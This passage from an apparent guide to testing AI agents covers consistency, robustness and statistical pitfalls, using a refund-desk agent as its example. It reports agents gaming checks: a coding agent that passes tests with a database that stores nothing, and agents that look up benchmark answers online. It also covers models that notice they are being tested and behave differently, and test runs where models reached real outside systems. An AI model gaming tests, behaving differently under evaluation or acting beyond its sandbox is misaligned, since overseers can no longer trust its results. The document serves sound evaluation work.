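Rabanser and colleagues measure how much an agent's success varies when it repeats a task. With T tasks, and p̂ₜ as the share of runs in which the agent succeeds on task t, outcome consistency is

C = (1/T) Σ (2p̂ₜ − 1)²

In one of their examples, an agent receives the same refund request five times and approves it three times. If approval is correct, the estimated success rate p̂ is 0.6 and the task's consistency score is only 0.04. Five successes would score 1, but so would five failures, so consistency needs to be reported alongside accuracy.

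Two agents with the same 60 percent accuracy can get different consistency scores. An agent that always succeeds on the same 60 percent of tasks scores 1. An agent with a 60 percent chance of success on every task scores close to 0.04 over many runs, but about 0.23 on average over five, because the results of a few runs often agree by chance. So consistency scores are comparable only if they come from the same number of runs.

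Two further measures compare the agent's steps, one by how often each type of action occurs and the other by the sequence of actions. In one run, the refund agent looks up the purchase, asks for confirmation and then pays. In another, it looks up the purchase, pays and then asks. The duty to confirm depends on the sequence, but the first measure ignores it and gives a perfect 1. The second is based on the number of edits needed to turn one sequence into the other. Here that is two edits in a sequence of three, so the score is 1 − 2/3, or about 0.33.

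Rabanser and colleagues calculate the robustness ratio described earlier separately for rewordings, changes to the agent's environment and tool faults. For the 200 requests above, the ratio would be 84/88, or about 0.95. The ratio doesn't measure how many individual verdicts changed. Capping it at 1 also biases it slightly downward, because random falls in accuracy lower the ratio but random rises above the original accuracy can't lift it past 1. An agent with no sensitivity will therefore score slightly below 1 on average.

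### Results for 15 models

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between March 2024 and May 2026 on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing, working with files and several steps of reasoning. The researchers used 26 airline tasks from τ-bench and left out 24 that had errors such as wrong answer keys. Agents attempted each task five times in its original wording, and GPT-4o wrote five rewordings of each. The researchers turned off random word choice in models that allowed it.

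Outcome consistency was still low for all the models. Agents were better at choosing the same types of action than at taking them in the same order. Larger models were not generally more consistent, and smaller ones often matched or beat them, perhaps because larger models have more ways to attempt a task. Over the period, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only slightly. Faulty answer keys don't seem to explain the inconsistency, since removing the 24 flawed tasks raised accuracy without reliably improving consistency or robustness.

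When the wording changed, most leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, but several lost a lot on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's airline tasks allow only a few valid sequences of tool calls, which limits the damage from a misreading, whereas on the open web a misreading can start a different search. The shop's agent is more like the airline agent, but with 26 tasks, a change on a single task can move accuracy by almost 4 points.

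Some rewordings also made tasks easier. In one GAIA-style question, the system must find the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A rewording names both France and Paris, which removes two steps. Variants like this can hide sensitivity to wording.

Most models scored close to 1 when tools failed or data formats changed. Rabanser and colleagues find it counterintuitive that agents cope with technical failures but not with rewordings. However, the fault test may have been mild. Each tool call has a 20 percent chance of a fault, and in the published pseudocode the test program retries a faulty call up to three times, with success rates of 30, 50 and 70 percent. All three retries would fail for 10.5 percent of faults (0.7 · 0.5 · 0.3), so a fault would reach the agent in about 2 percent of all calls. In the paper's text, the agent does the retrying, so the actual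 test may have been harsher. If the test followed the pseudocode, its mildness would help explain why *When Tools Fail*, which put lasting faults in essential tools, found much larger losses.

### Sixteen answers in a row

*Humanity's First Exam* combines repetition and variation in one score. Faisal (2026) explains in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that a model passes a family of four related prompts only if it answers all four correctly on each of four tries, for a total of 16 correct answers. The best five models averaged 85.8 percent on this measure, compared with 96 to 98 percent on single tries.

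The fall of more than 10 points does not measure sensitivity. If a model answered every prompt correctly 99 percent of the time, whatever the wording, and its mistakes were independent, it would pass 0.99¹⁶, or about 85 percent, of the families. To isolate the effect of the variants, a tester would have to compare 16 tries spread over four prompts with 16 tries at the original prompt.

The score is more useful as a measure of the gap between a model's best and dependable performance. Kelly and colleagues subtract the share of families a model solves every time from the share it solves at least once. The difference ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points across the 18 models. The weakest model solved nearly every family at least once but only 18.6 percent every time, so a shop couldn't rely on it even for tasks it is able to do.

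Kelly and colleagues kept a seed prompt only if at least one of five models had failed it in four tries. This removed the questions that were easy for all five, so these failure rates don't represent everyday use. Human raters also made mistakes, averaging 90.8 percent on a single attempt at the seed questions, according to Faisal.

### Variants of one seed

GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.8 percent of single tries correctly and passed 92.4 percent of the families. If its mistakes had been independent, it would have passed only 0.978¹⁶, or about 70 percent, of them. Its mistakes must therefore cluster in a few families.

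This clustering matters for the shop's statistics. Suppose its 200 pairs had come from 20 requests with ten rewordings each, rather than from 200 different requests. If results from the same request have a correlation of 0.5, the formula used earlier for correlated judges shows that the pairs carry about as much information as

200 / (1 + 9 · 0.5) ≈ 36

independent ones. McNemar's test assumes independent pairs, so it would make the evidence look much stronger than it is. All 12 losses might come from two orders with confusing purchase dates, in which case the shop has learned about those orders and very little about curt customers.

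One remedy is to average the results for each seed and then compare the 20 averages. Another is to resample whole families when calculating the margin of error. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that the benchmark resamples its 136 families 10,000 times instead of treating its 544 prompts as separate. The shop would usually learn more from 100 new requests with one rewording each than from 100 more rewordings of the kettle message.

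### Testing many operators

A tester who tries enough operators will eventually find one that seems to do harm. Suppose 20 operators have no effect, and the tester counts every p-value below 0.05 as a finding. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false finding is up to

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64 percent

Splitting the results further makes this worse. Twenty operators on five rules give 100 comparisons, and about five of them could look significant by chance.

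The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/20 = 0.0025 for 20 operators. With 16 changed verdicts, a split of 14 to 2 would not meet this threshold, and the tester would need at least 15 to 1. With this correction, a small suite will miss many real effects.

It is often better to pick out suspicious operators in a first round of tests and check them in a second round with new seed cases. The second round also gives a fairer estimate of the loss. The operator that looks worst among 20 probably looks that bad partly by chance, so its measured loss will tend to be smaller in the second round.

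### No failures in 300 cases

Suppose the agent passes all 300 cases in a test. If its true failure rate is p and the cases are independent, the probability of seeing no failures is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this to 5 percent gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.0099

If the system passes all 300 cases, the 95 percent upper bound on its failure rate is about 1 percent. For n cases without a failure, the bound is about 3/n, so showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 cases. At 10,000 refund requests a month, a failure rate of 1 percent would mean 100 wrong decisions a month, so a perfect score on 300 cases may not be enough for the shop.

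If the oracle catches only 90 percent of violations, the bound rises to about 1.1 percent. If the 300 cases are ten close variants of each of 30 requests, they may provide little more evidence than 30 independent cases, for which the bound is 9.5 percent.

The hardest condition to meet is that the cases come from the population the shop cares about. A random sample of last month's refund requests qualifies, as long as customers keep writing in the same way. If a tester invented the three hundred cases or a search program generated them, passing them all puts no upper bound on the failure rate in use, however difficult and varied they are.

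For many agents, no such population exists yet. Rabanser and colleagues explain that classical reliability engineering defines reliability as the probability of working without failure for a given time under given conditions. This requires a known distribution of demands, but a general agent may encounter any web page, tool or instruction. They therefore offer their measures as a practical start, not as estimates of that probability. A refund desk can sample its stored conversations, though it would need a new sample after opening in another country or adding a product line.

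### Average and worst cases

Let F(t) be the probability that the agent fails under alteration t. If a tester tries k of the alterations in a permitted set A, then

(1/k) Σ F(tⱼ) ≤ max F(tⱼ) ≤ max F(t) over all t in A

The first quantity is the average failure rate over the tested alterations, the second is the worst rate among them, and the third is the true worst case. Suppose the shop tries 50 wordings of a day-31 request. The agent always refuses 49 of them, but it pays in 80 percent of runs on the 50th, which mentions a manager's approval. The average failure rate is 1.6 percent and the worst found is 80 percent. The true worst case is at least as bad, since an untried wording might work every time.

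The average result helps predict costs if each wording is as common in the test as it is among customers. The worst result found matters more when customers can choose their words to get the outcome they want, since anyone who discovers the sentence about the manager can reuse it and post it online. Neither result is enough to promise that the agent will never pay on day 31.

Most robustness scores are averages, including the ratios above and Golsefid's Stability. The Collapse Point also depends on average accuracy at each level of severity. A family score in *Humanity's First Exam* is stricter because one wrong answer out of 16 is enough to fail, but it covers only four prompts.

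Averages are especially misleading when some failures do much more harm than others. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves safely 99 percent of the time may cause a catastrophe the other 1 percent. They calculate a separate safety score by multiplying the share of tasks with violations by the average severity of those violations, then subtracting the product from 1. Severity ranges from 0.25 for low to 1 for high, so an agent with high-severity violations in 1 percent of tasks scores 0.99, the same as an agent with low-severity violations in 4 percent. A shop should therefore look at the two components, which the paper also reports, and read the severe cases individually.

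### When a change is the cause

A tester can attribute a higher failure rate to a change if the two sets of runs differ only in that change and the difference in failure rates is too large to be explained by chance. The model, tools, policy and oracle must be the same, and the tester should alternate between runs of the two versions. Rabanser and colleagues list server load among the reasons identical inputs can produce different outputs, so running all the originals at night and all the rewordings at noon could create a false difference.

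Showing that a rewording changes the pass rate for a single request takes more runs than testers might expect. Suppose the agent passes the original kettle message in nine of ten runs and a rewording in five of ten. If the wording made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about 14 percent of the time. With the same pass rates over 40 runs of each message, that would happen less than once in a thousand times.

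Even then, the conclusion applies to the failure rate, not to individual failures. If the rate rises from 10 to 50 percent, about one in five failures on the reworded message would have been expected with the original wording, and the tester can't tell which ones. The result also doesn't show which change in wording matters, because "kettle drips everywhere, want a refund" is shorter and less polite than the original and isn't a full sentence.

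Agent tests often change several things together. At the medium setting, the environment test by Rabanser and colleagues renames data fields, rewrites times, capitalises status values and wraps the whole response in an extra layer. If accuracy falls, the result doesn't show which change caused it. In the rewording tests on τ-bench, the simulated customer also keeps the new style in later messages, so a failure may come from one of those rather than from the opening request.

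To separate two changes, the tester needs all four combinations. Suppose the shop tests curt wording and a second kettle in the customer's order history, in cases where the request makes clear which kettle leaks. The results might look like this:

| | One kettle in the history | Two kettles in the history |
|---|---|---|
| Polite request | 95% pass | 90% pass |
| Curt request | 94% pass | 70% pass |

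Curt wording alone causes a drop of 1 point, and the second kettle alone causes one of 5. Together they lead to a 25-point drop, 19 more than the sum of the separate drops. A shop that tested each change only separately would have considered both fairly harmless. If it had tested only the combination, it might have blamed the customer's tone.

Four changes already require 16 combinations. Starting from the failing combination and undoing one change at a time takes fewer tests, though each version needs enough runs to measure its pass rate. In the example, removing either change restores most of the lost performance, so the shop could fix the problem by making the agent check which kettle the customer means, without needing customers to write more politely.

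## Known weaknesses of automatically generated test sets

A test set can consist entirely of valid cases with correct verdicts and still be a poor test of the specification. The cases may be too easy to reveal a fault, or the developer may have adjusted the agent until it passed these specific cases. These weaknesses belong to the set as a whole, so reading cases one at a time won't expose them.

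### The database that stored nothing

*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent asked to speed up a key-value store, a simple database that saves a value under a name and returns it on request. The agent's version was six times faster and passed every correctness test, but it no longer stored anything. The test values followed a predictable pattern, so the program calculated each value on request.

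Krentsel and colleagues explain the failure by two gaps. The *requirement gap* is the difference between what people want and what they have written down. The *model gap* is the difference between the conditions in the tests and those in real use. ("Model" here means a picture of the surroundings, not a language model.)

| | In the database | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement gap | Nobody wrote that the store must keep the values users supply | The policy doesn't forbid refunding the same kettle twice |
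| Model gap | Test values were predictable, while real ones can be anything | Simulated customers always know their order number |

The two gaps need separate fixes, because making the test values unpredictable would not have added the missing requirement to store them to the text, and adding that requirement would not have made the values more realistic. Measuring rule coverage does not reveal either gap.

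A third gap, the *evaluation gap*, arises when tests accept a system that breaks a written requirement under conditions the tests are supposed to represent. A formal proof can close this gap for a conventional program. Krentsel and colleagues argue that nobody can generally certify that the other two gaps are closed, because people often discover what they want only when they see the system do something else. In one of their examples, an agent processes its first four-figure refund, and only then does the business realise that a person should approve large refunds.

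*FeatureArc* (2026) illustrates part of the requirement gap. In this benchmark, coding agents extend a program in stages, and hidden tests check each stage. In a sample of 60 failed stages, the first expectation the agent missed was explicit in the specifications in 34 cases and followed from them in 12. In the other 14, it followed only from the existing code. A test generator working from the specifications alone would have had no basis for testing those 14 expectations.

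Tests can also require details that the specification never mentions. *What the Specification Did Not Say* (Ding, 2026) examined 98 graded programming milestones and found that 25 had a test that depended on a name or path the agent couldn't infer. Units of code with such a dependency failed in 80.6 percent of runs, compared with 48.4 percent for similar units without one. Across four other benchmarks, the problem affected at least a third of tasks whose specifications were release notes or model-written summaries, but almost none of the tasks that people had screened or written to match their tests.

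This supports having someone who knows the business compare the tests with the specification. Adding automated reviewers would help less, because they read the same incomplete documents. Krentsel and colleagues recommend asking reviewers to look for behaviour that satisfies every requirement but defeats their purpose. For example, a refund-desk employee might point out that an agent could follow the whole policy and still send the money to an expired card.

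### How many planted faults generated tests catch

The evaluation gap is easier to measure, because a tester can plant faults and count how many a test suite detects. Researchers have recently done this on a large scale for coding agents that write tests from specifications, though the programs under test were ordinary software rather than AI systems.

*TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) uses 165 open-source command-line applications, each with a detailed specification, a working reference program and reference tests. It also includes an average of 74 faulty copies of each application, each breaking a single requirement. A coding agent writes a complete test suite from the specification alone. The benchmark discards any generated test that fails on the correct program, then calculates the mutation score from the rest. The last column below shows how well programs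 written by the same agents from the same specifications did on the reference tests.

| Model | Valid tests | Mutation score | Reference tests passed by its own program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.1% | 55.5% | 91.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 94.3% | 50.1% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88.2% | 37.9% | 86.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.4% | 37.7% | 86.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 78.1% | 28.6% | 66.8% |
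| GPT-5.6 Luna | 74.1% | 19.3% | 65.4% |

On average, 88 percent of the generated tests were valid, but even the best suites missed over 40 percent of the faults. Unclear specifications don't explain the missed faults. The stronger agents wrote good programs from the same text, and letting GPT-5.6 Sol also run the correct program raised its mutation score only from 37.7 to 38.1 percent.

The test suites were often too small, and many tests left out important combinations of inputs. For example, one search command had to accept several files, and a faulty copy ignored the second file. Claude's test supplied two files and caught the fault, but Sol's supplied only one and missed it. Other tests checked too little. In one test, Claude requested a script for a particular command-line shell but checked only that the result was long and mentioned commands, so a script for a different shell passed.

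The faults were harder to find than typical bugs. Egashira and colleagues refined them to be narrow, and for 73 percent of them, only one reference test catches the fault. The mutation scores therefore don't estimate the share of real bugs that the suites would find. The specifications, however, were unusually helpful. On 30 applications, Sol scored 25.5 percent with the benchmark's specifications and 4.0 percent with the developers' documentation.

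*SpecEngineeringBench* (Zhang, 2026) found a similar pattern with recorded defects. Seven coding agents wrote tests for 100 tasks from 78 Python projects without being told what to test. Their tests passed 91.47 percent of the time on working code and covered 80.48 percent of the relevant code. But their fail-to-pass rate, which measures how often tests fail on the defective code and pass on the corrected code, was only 26.36 percent.

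Covering every requirement doesn't guarantee strong tests either. In *FeatureArc*, agents wrote tests for their own programs. The programs still failed the hidden tests at 45 percent of the stages where the agents' tests targeted every criterion in the specification.

These percentages don't carry over to tests of AI behaviour. A refund agent may make a mistake in only some conversations, and its tests rely on simulated customers and judges. The difference between valid tests and strong ones should still apply. A polite request on day 29 is a valid case and covers the refund rule, but it is a weak test because almost any agent will handle it correctly.

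AgenTest's results for customer-service agents provide some direct evidence that generated tests miss violated rules. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it found 82 percent of the violated rules found by at least one of the methods compared. The true share is lower if there were violated rules that no method found.

### Planting faults in an agent

A shop can measure its own suite by changing the agent's instructions and running the tests again. How much it learns depends on the changes it chooses:

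| Planted fault | A case that can detect it | A case that can't |
|---|---|---|
| The limit is 300 days instead of 30 | Kettle, day 60 | Kettle, day 29 |
| The limit is 31 days instead of 30 | Kettle, day 31 | Kettle, day 60 |
| One confirmation covers the whole conversation | A kettle and a toaster | A kettle alone |
| The agent refuses every refund | Kettle, day 29 | Kettle, day 31 |

A suite can easily score 100 percent if all the planted faults are as crude as the first. The last row is a useful control because it shows whether an agent can get a good result without doing the work. *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation* (Ghosh, 2026) includes a similar control. According to a Korean summary, *Hugging Face가 공개한 에이전트 평가를 위한 구축 가이드* (2026), each task was to fit curves to measurements of graphene and report a ratio. A script that skipped the fitting still got the expected ratio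 in all eight tasks. It would have earned full marks without an added check of the fitted values.

An altered instruction may change an agent's behaviour only some of the time. If a planted fault causes a mistake in 20 percent of runs of a suitable test case, five runs have only a 67 percent chance of revealing it.

The unaltered agent also makes mistakes, so the tester should count a fault as detected only if the altered agent fails clearly more often. The tester should also confirm by hand that the altered agent misbehaves, because if the model does not follow the new instruction, there is no fault for the suite to detect.

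Faults planted in the agent's instructions may not resemble the model's own failures, such as giving in to a customer who asks five times. Confirmed violations from earlier versions of the agent are a good supplement if the shop can still run those versions.

More computation may improve a test suite that scores badly. Egashira and colleagues raised Sol's mutation score from 31.3 to 46.5 percent by increasing its reasoning effort from the lowest to the highest setting they tried, at about five times the cost.

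### Tests that copy the system's mistakes

When a model that writes tests has access to the existing system as well as the specification, its tests can accept the system's mistakes as correct behaviour.

*SpecGuardBench* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents one requirement and a program, and had them write checks for the requirement. It then ran those checks on a correct program, a faulty one and alternatives that satisfied the requirement in other ways. Even the best agent's checks gave the right verdict on all of these programs in only 62.9 percent of the 291 tasks.

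In the main experiment, the agents saw a correct program. Zhong and colleagues then repeated the experiment on 100 of the tasks, showing the agents the faulty program instead without telling them it was faulty. The share of tasks in which every verdict was correct fell by 19 to 31 percentage points. Claude Opus 5's checks caught the fault in 33 percent of tasks, down from 66 percent, and rejected the correct program in 31 percent, up from 4 percent.

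If the shop's agent wrongly treats day 30 as too late, a generator that studies the agent's past conversations might write a test that requires a refusal on day 30. The tester should therefore have the checks written from the policy before the generator sees any of the agent's replies.

Running the checks on a second agent that behaves acceptably but differently can reveal checks that wrongly reject permitted behaviour. On 100 tasks in the main experiment, GLM-5.3's checks never rejected the correct program the model had seen, but on 12 of them they rejected a permitted alternative.

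### Repetitive cases

*Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) gives one reason why generated texts are repetitive. A model that writes them in separate batches has no record of the earlier ones, so it keeps producing its most probable ideas. For example, if it generates a thousand customers, most may be polite and have one broken appliance.

*Generative Data Refinement* (2025) compares conversations that a model invented with real online posts that a model rewrote to remove toxic content. The invented conversations formed dense clusters, while the rewritten posts were slightly more varied than the originals. The study concerns training data, but a tester can likewise either invent customers or rewrite stored requests to remove personal details.

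When there are no records to rewrite, the tester can have the generator write as different characters. *Beyond Static Benchmarks* (2026), a study of generated harmful comments, found that this made every model's text more varied, with a larger vocabulary and less repeated phrasing.

Cases with varied wording may still test the same thing. Fifty customers with distinctive voices may all ask about a kettle on day 29. The shop should also count how many combinations of date, price, number of items and customer behaviour its cases cover. *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (2026) removes duplicates before counting failures. It also compares the variety of failures in samples of equal size, so that a method's failures don't look more varied just because it found more of them.

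Running the same generator again may add little. In *Grounding AI Agents in Contracts* (2026), coding agents wrote tests for 90 known bugs, with up to five runs each. For 59 of the bugs, the ordinary agent's runs either all detected the bug or all missed it, so the extra runs made no difference. A second agent, which worked from explicit specifications, detected some of the bugs that the ordinary agent always missed, in some of its runs.

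### Generators with shared blind spots

A generated test set can also favour the model that wrote it. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, had models write texts for a translation test and grade the translations. Each model ranked itself first, contrary to the other models' ranking. The bias came from both the texts and the grading, and was larger when the same model did both. Instructing the models to vary their texts did not remove the bias, although more diverse texts reduced it somewhat.

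If the shop's agent and its test generator run on the same model, the simulated customers may write in a style that the agent handles unusually well. Generating a second test set with another company's model and reporting the results separately would show whether the agent's scores differ. A difference wouldn't prove that the shared model helped the agent, since one generator may write harder cases. To distinguish between these explanations, the shop would need to test an agent built on each model against both sets.

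Several generators together still miss many of the same faults. In *TestSuiteBench*, the suites by Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol detected about 54, 38 and 38 percent of the faults. If their misses had been independent, the three together would have detected

1 − 0.46 · 0.62 · 0.62 ≈ 82 percent

They actually detected 59 percent, only 5 points more than Claude's suites alone. No suite caught the other 41 percent.

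Changing the method of generating tests may expose more failures than changing the model that writes them. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the other test sources added 22 percent to AgenTest's count of violated rules. In the other study, adding two models' test suites to Claude's increased the number of detected faults by 8 percent. The two studies are too different for a firm conclusion, but a team that already uses one generator should probably draw its next tests from real complaints and experienced staff.

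### Scenarios that models recognise as tests

Generated scenarios can look artificial. If a customer is called Test User and has order number 12345, the model may identify the conversation as a test, and may then follow the policy more carefully than it would with a real customer.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes two ways to measure whether a model recognises that it is being tested. The unprompted measure counts how often the model mentions being tested in its reasoning or answers. The prompted measure asks the model to distinguish tests from real use. For comparison, the institute collected real tasks from its staff's work with the coding agent Claude Code. Combining real and artificial tasks with real and artificial surroundings can show whether the model recognises a test by its task or its surroundings.

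The unprompted measure can miss a model that recognises a test but doesn't mention it. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) includes a warning about this in its grading instructions for judges. The prompted measure can overstate how often models consider whether they are being tested, because a model that can identify a test when asked may not think about it otherwise.

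The shop most needs to know whether recognising a test changes the agent's decisions. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) contains pairs of opening sentences that could help, such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". The shop could run its day-31 cases with each opening. If the agent wrongly pays more often when told the customer is real, the ordinary test results probably understate the risk. Finding no difference would be some reassurance, though the agent may not believe the opening sentence.

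Human ratings of realism don't show whether a model can recognise a scenario as a test. For *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), people reviewed every machine-written scenario before the researchers used it. A hundred raters, five per scenario, then judged whether the situations in a sample of 100 scenarios were plausible, clear and natural, and gave them an average of 4.10 out of 5 for realism. A model might still recognise a plausible scenario as a test from details that people overlook.

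Models can also mistake real systems for part of a test. Krentsel and colleagues describe a review of 141,006 evaluation runs of Claude models. In three runs, a badly configured test environment let the models reach the internet, where they accessed real systems belonging to three organisations and treated those systems as part of the exercise. Test environments therefore need technical limits on what the agent can reach.

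Real usage records are the most direct remedy, and they also narrow the model gap. The shop can replay stored requests, or run a new agent on live requests without letting it reply or pay (a *shadow deployment*). Stored conversations become less useful after the agent's first reply, because the customer's next message was an answer to the old agent. A simulated customer can take over from there. Records contain few rare situations, so the shop still needs generated cases for those.

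### Cases that every model passes

A test that every model passes can't distinguish between them. Sun, Barrett and Koyejo, in *ai coding benchmarks need proofs not just tests*, argue that coding benchmarks lose their value this way as models improve, because a limited number of tests can't separate correct code from code that only looks right. Steunebrink (2026), in *How to Create a Benchmark*, recommends tasks at the edge of what current models can do.

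This advice suits comparisons between models better than tests of a specification. The shop should keep its day-29 case even if every agent passes, because a later version might not. But it should report easy cases separately from hard ones. If 900 of the 1,000 cases are easy, an agent that passes 98 percent overall could still have failed 20 of the 100 hard ones.

Some test cases are easy to pass only because they check nothing. *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Behaviorally Adequate Test Generation from Software Requirements* (2026) notes that a generated scenario can pass even if all its test steps are empty. Planted faults help find these cases. *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (2026) removes programming tests that faulty programs also pass, then selects a varied set from the rest. In one example, the researchers selected 40 of the 248 remaining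 tests. Some of the generated tests had impossible inputs and rejected correct answers, so a test that catches faulty programs still needs a validity check.

Cases that every agent fails are also worth reviewing. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (2026) treats them as probable errors in the specification or the checker until someone has reviewed them. In one test, three agents had to locate a fault in an electricity network, and all correctly named the same section. They failed because the checker's expected answer was a different section, due to an off-by-one error.

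### Tuning the agent on its own tests

Developers use failed tests to improve an agent. They add a sentence to the system prompt, run the suite again and repeat until the agent passes. The score then partly measures how well they have fitted the prompt to those cases.

*FeatureArc* shows that passing a test can mean little after a system has been tuned against it. The coding agents revised their programs using tests they had written themselves, and these tests passed at the end of 73.8 percent of stages. Only 52.7 percent of those stages also passed the hidden tests, barely more than the 50.4 percent for all stages. Both the tuning and the weakness of the agents' tests contribute to this result.

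Choosing the best of many versions inflates its score even if nobody studies the individual cases. Suppose a developer tries 20 prompts on 200 cases, and each prompt has a true pass rate of 90 percent. Each measured rate varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 2.1 percentage points. If the prompts' results are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 94 percent on average, although it is no better than the others. Results on the same cases are usually correlated, which makes the effect smaller.

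The usual remedy is a *held-out set*, which is kept from the developers and used only to check a finished version. Krentsel and colleagues recommend this for final evaluations, as does Lorica (2026) in *One question I'd ask every team building agents*. The shop should divide its seed cases before generating any variants. Otherwise one rewording of the kettle request may end up in the development set and another in the held-out set, and the second will no longer be new to the developers. If the agent passes 98 percent of the development cases and 90 percent of equally difficult held-out cases, the 8-point gap is a rough measure of how much the agent has been tuned to the development cases.

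Agents that can browse the web may find the test cases there. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Narayanan, 2025) reports on 21,730 agent runs across nine benchmarks. The logs showed agents searching for the benchmark online instead of solving the task. A company's private test cases are safer, provided the agent can't open the folder that contains them.

A held-out test set also becomes less reliable with use. Each time developers see a result and change the agent in response, they learn something about the hidden cases, so the set regularly needs new ones.

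### Renewing the suite

Newly written tests can find faults that an established suite misses. *SWE-Proof* (2026) started with program repairs that had passed every test in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark. An automated auditor then wrote new tests for each repair, looking for differences from the developers' own solution. For 26.8 percent of the repairs, it found a test that the developers' solution passed and the repair failed. Some of these repairs may still be acceptable, because not every difference is a fault.

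Failures in real use are another source of new cases. Krentsel and colleagues recommend finding out whether the system, the requirements, the test conditions or the tests were at fault, then correcting the right one. If the shop's agent refunds the same kettle twice, the policy needs a sentence forbidding this, in addition to a new test. Otherwise, the next tester who generates cases from the policy will miss it again.

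A changed rule requires new tests even when the old ones still pass. *Who Keeps the Spec Honest?* (Eisele, 2026) describes a shopping-cart policy whose time limit went from 30 to 90 days. The old tests kept passing and were still linked to their requirements, but none checked the new limit. If a shop makes the same change to its refund policy, the old test that expects a refusal on day 31 should fail once the agent follows the new rule. If no old test fails, either the agent hasn't adopted the new limit or the suite never properly tested the old one.
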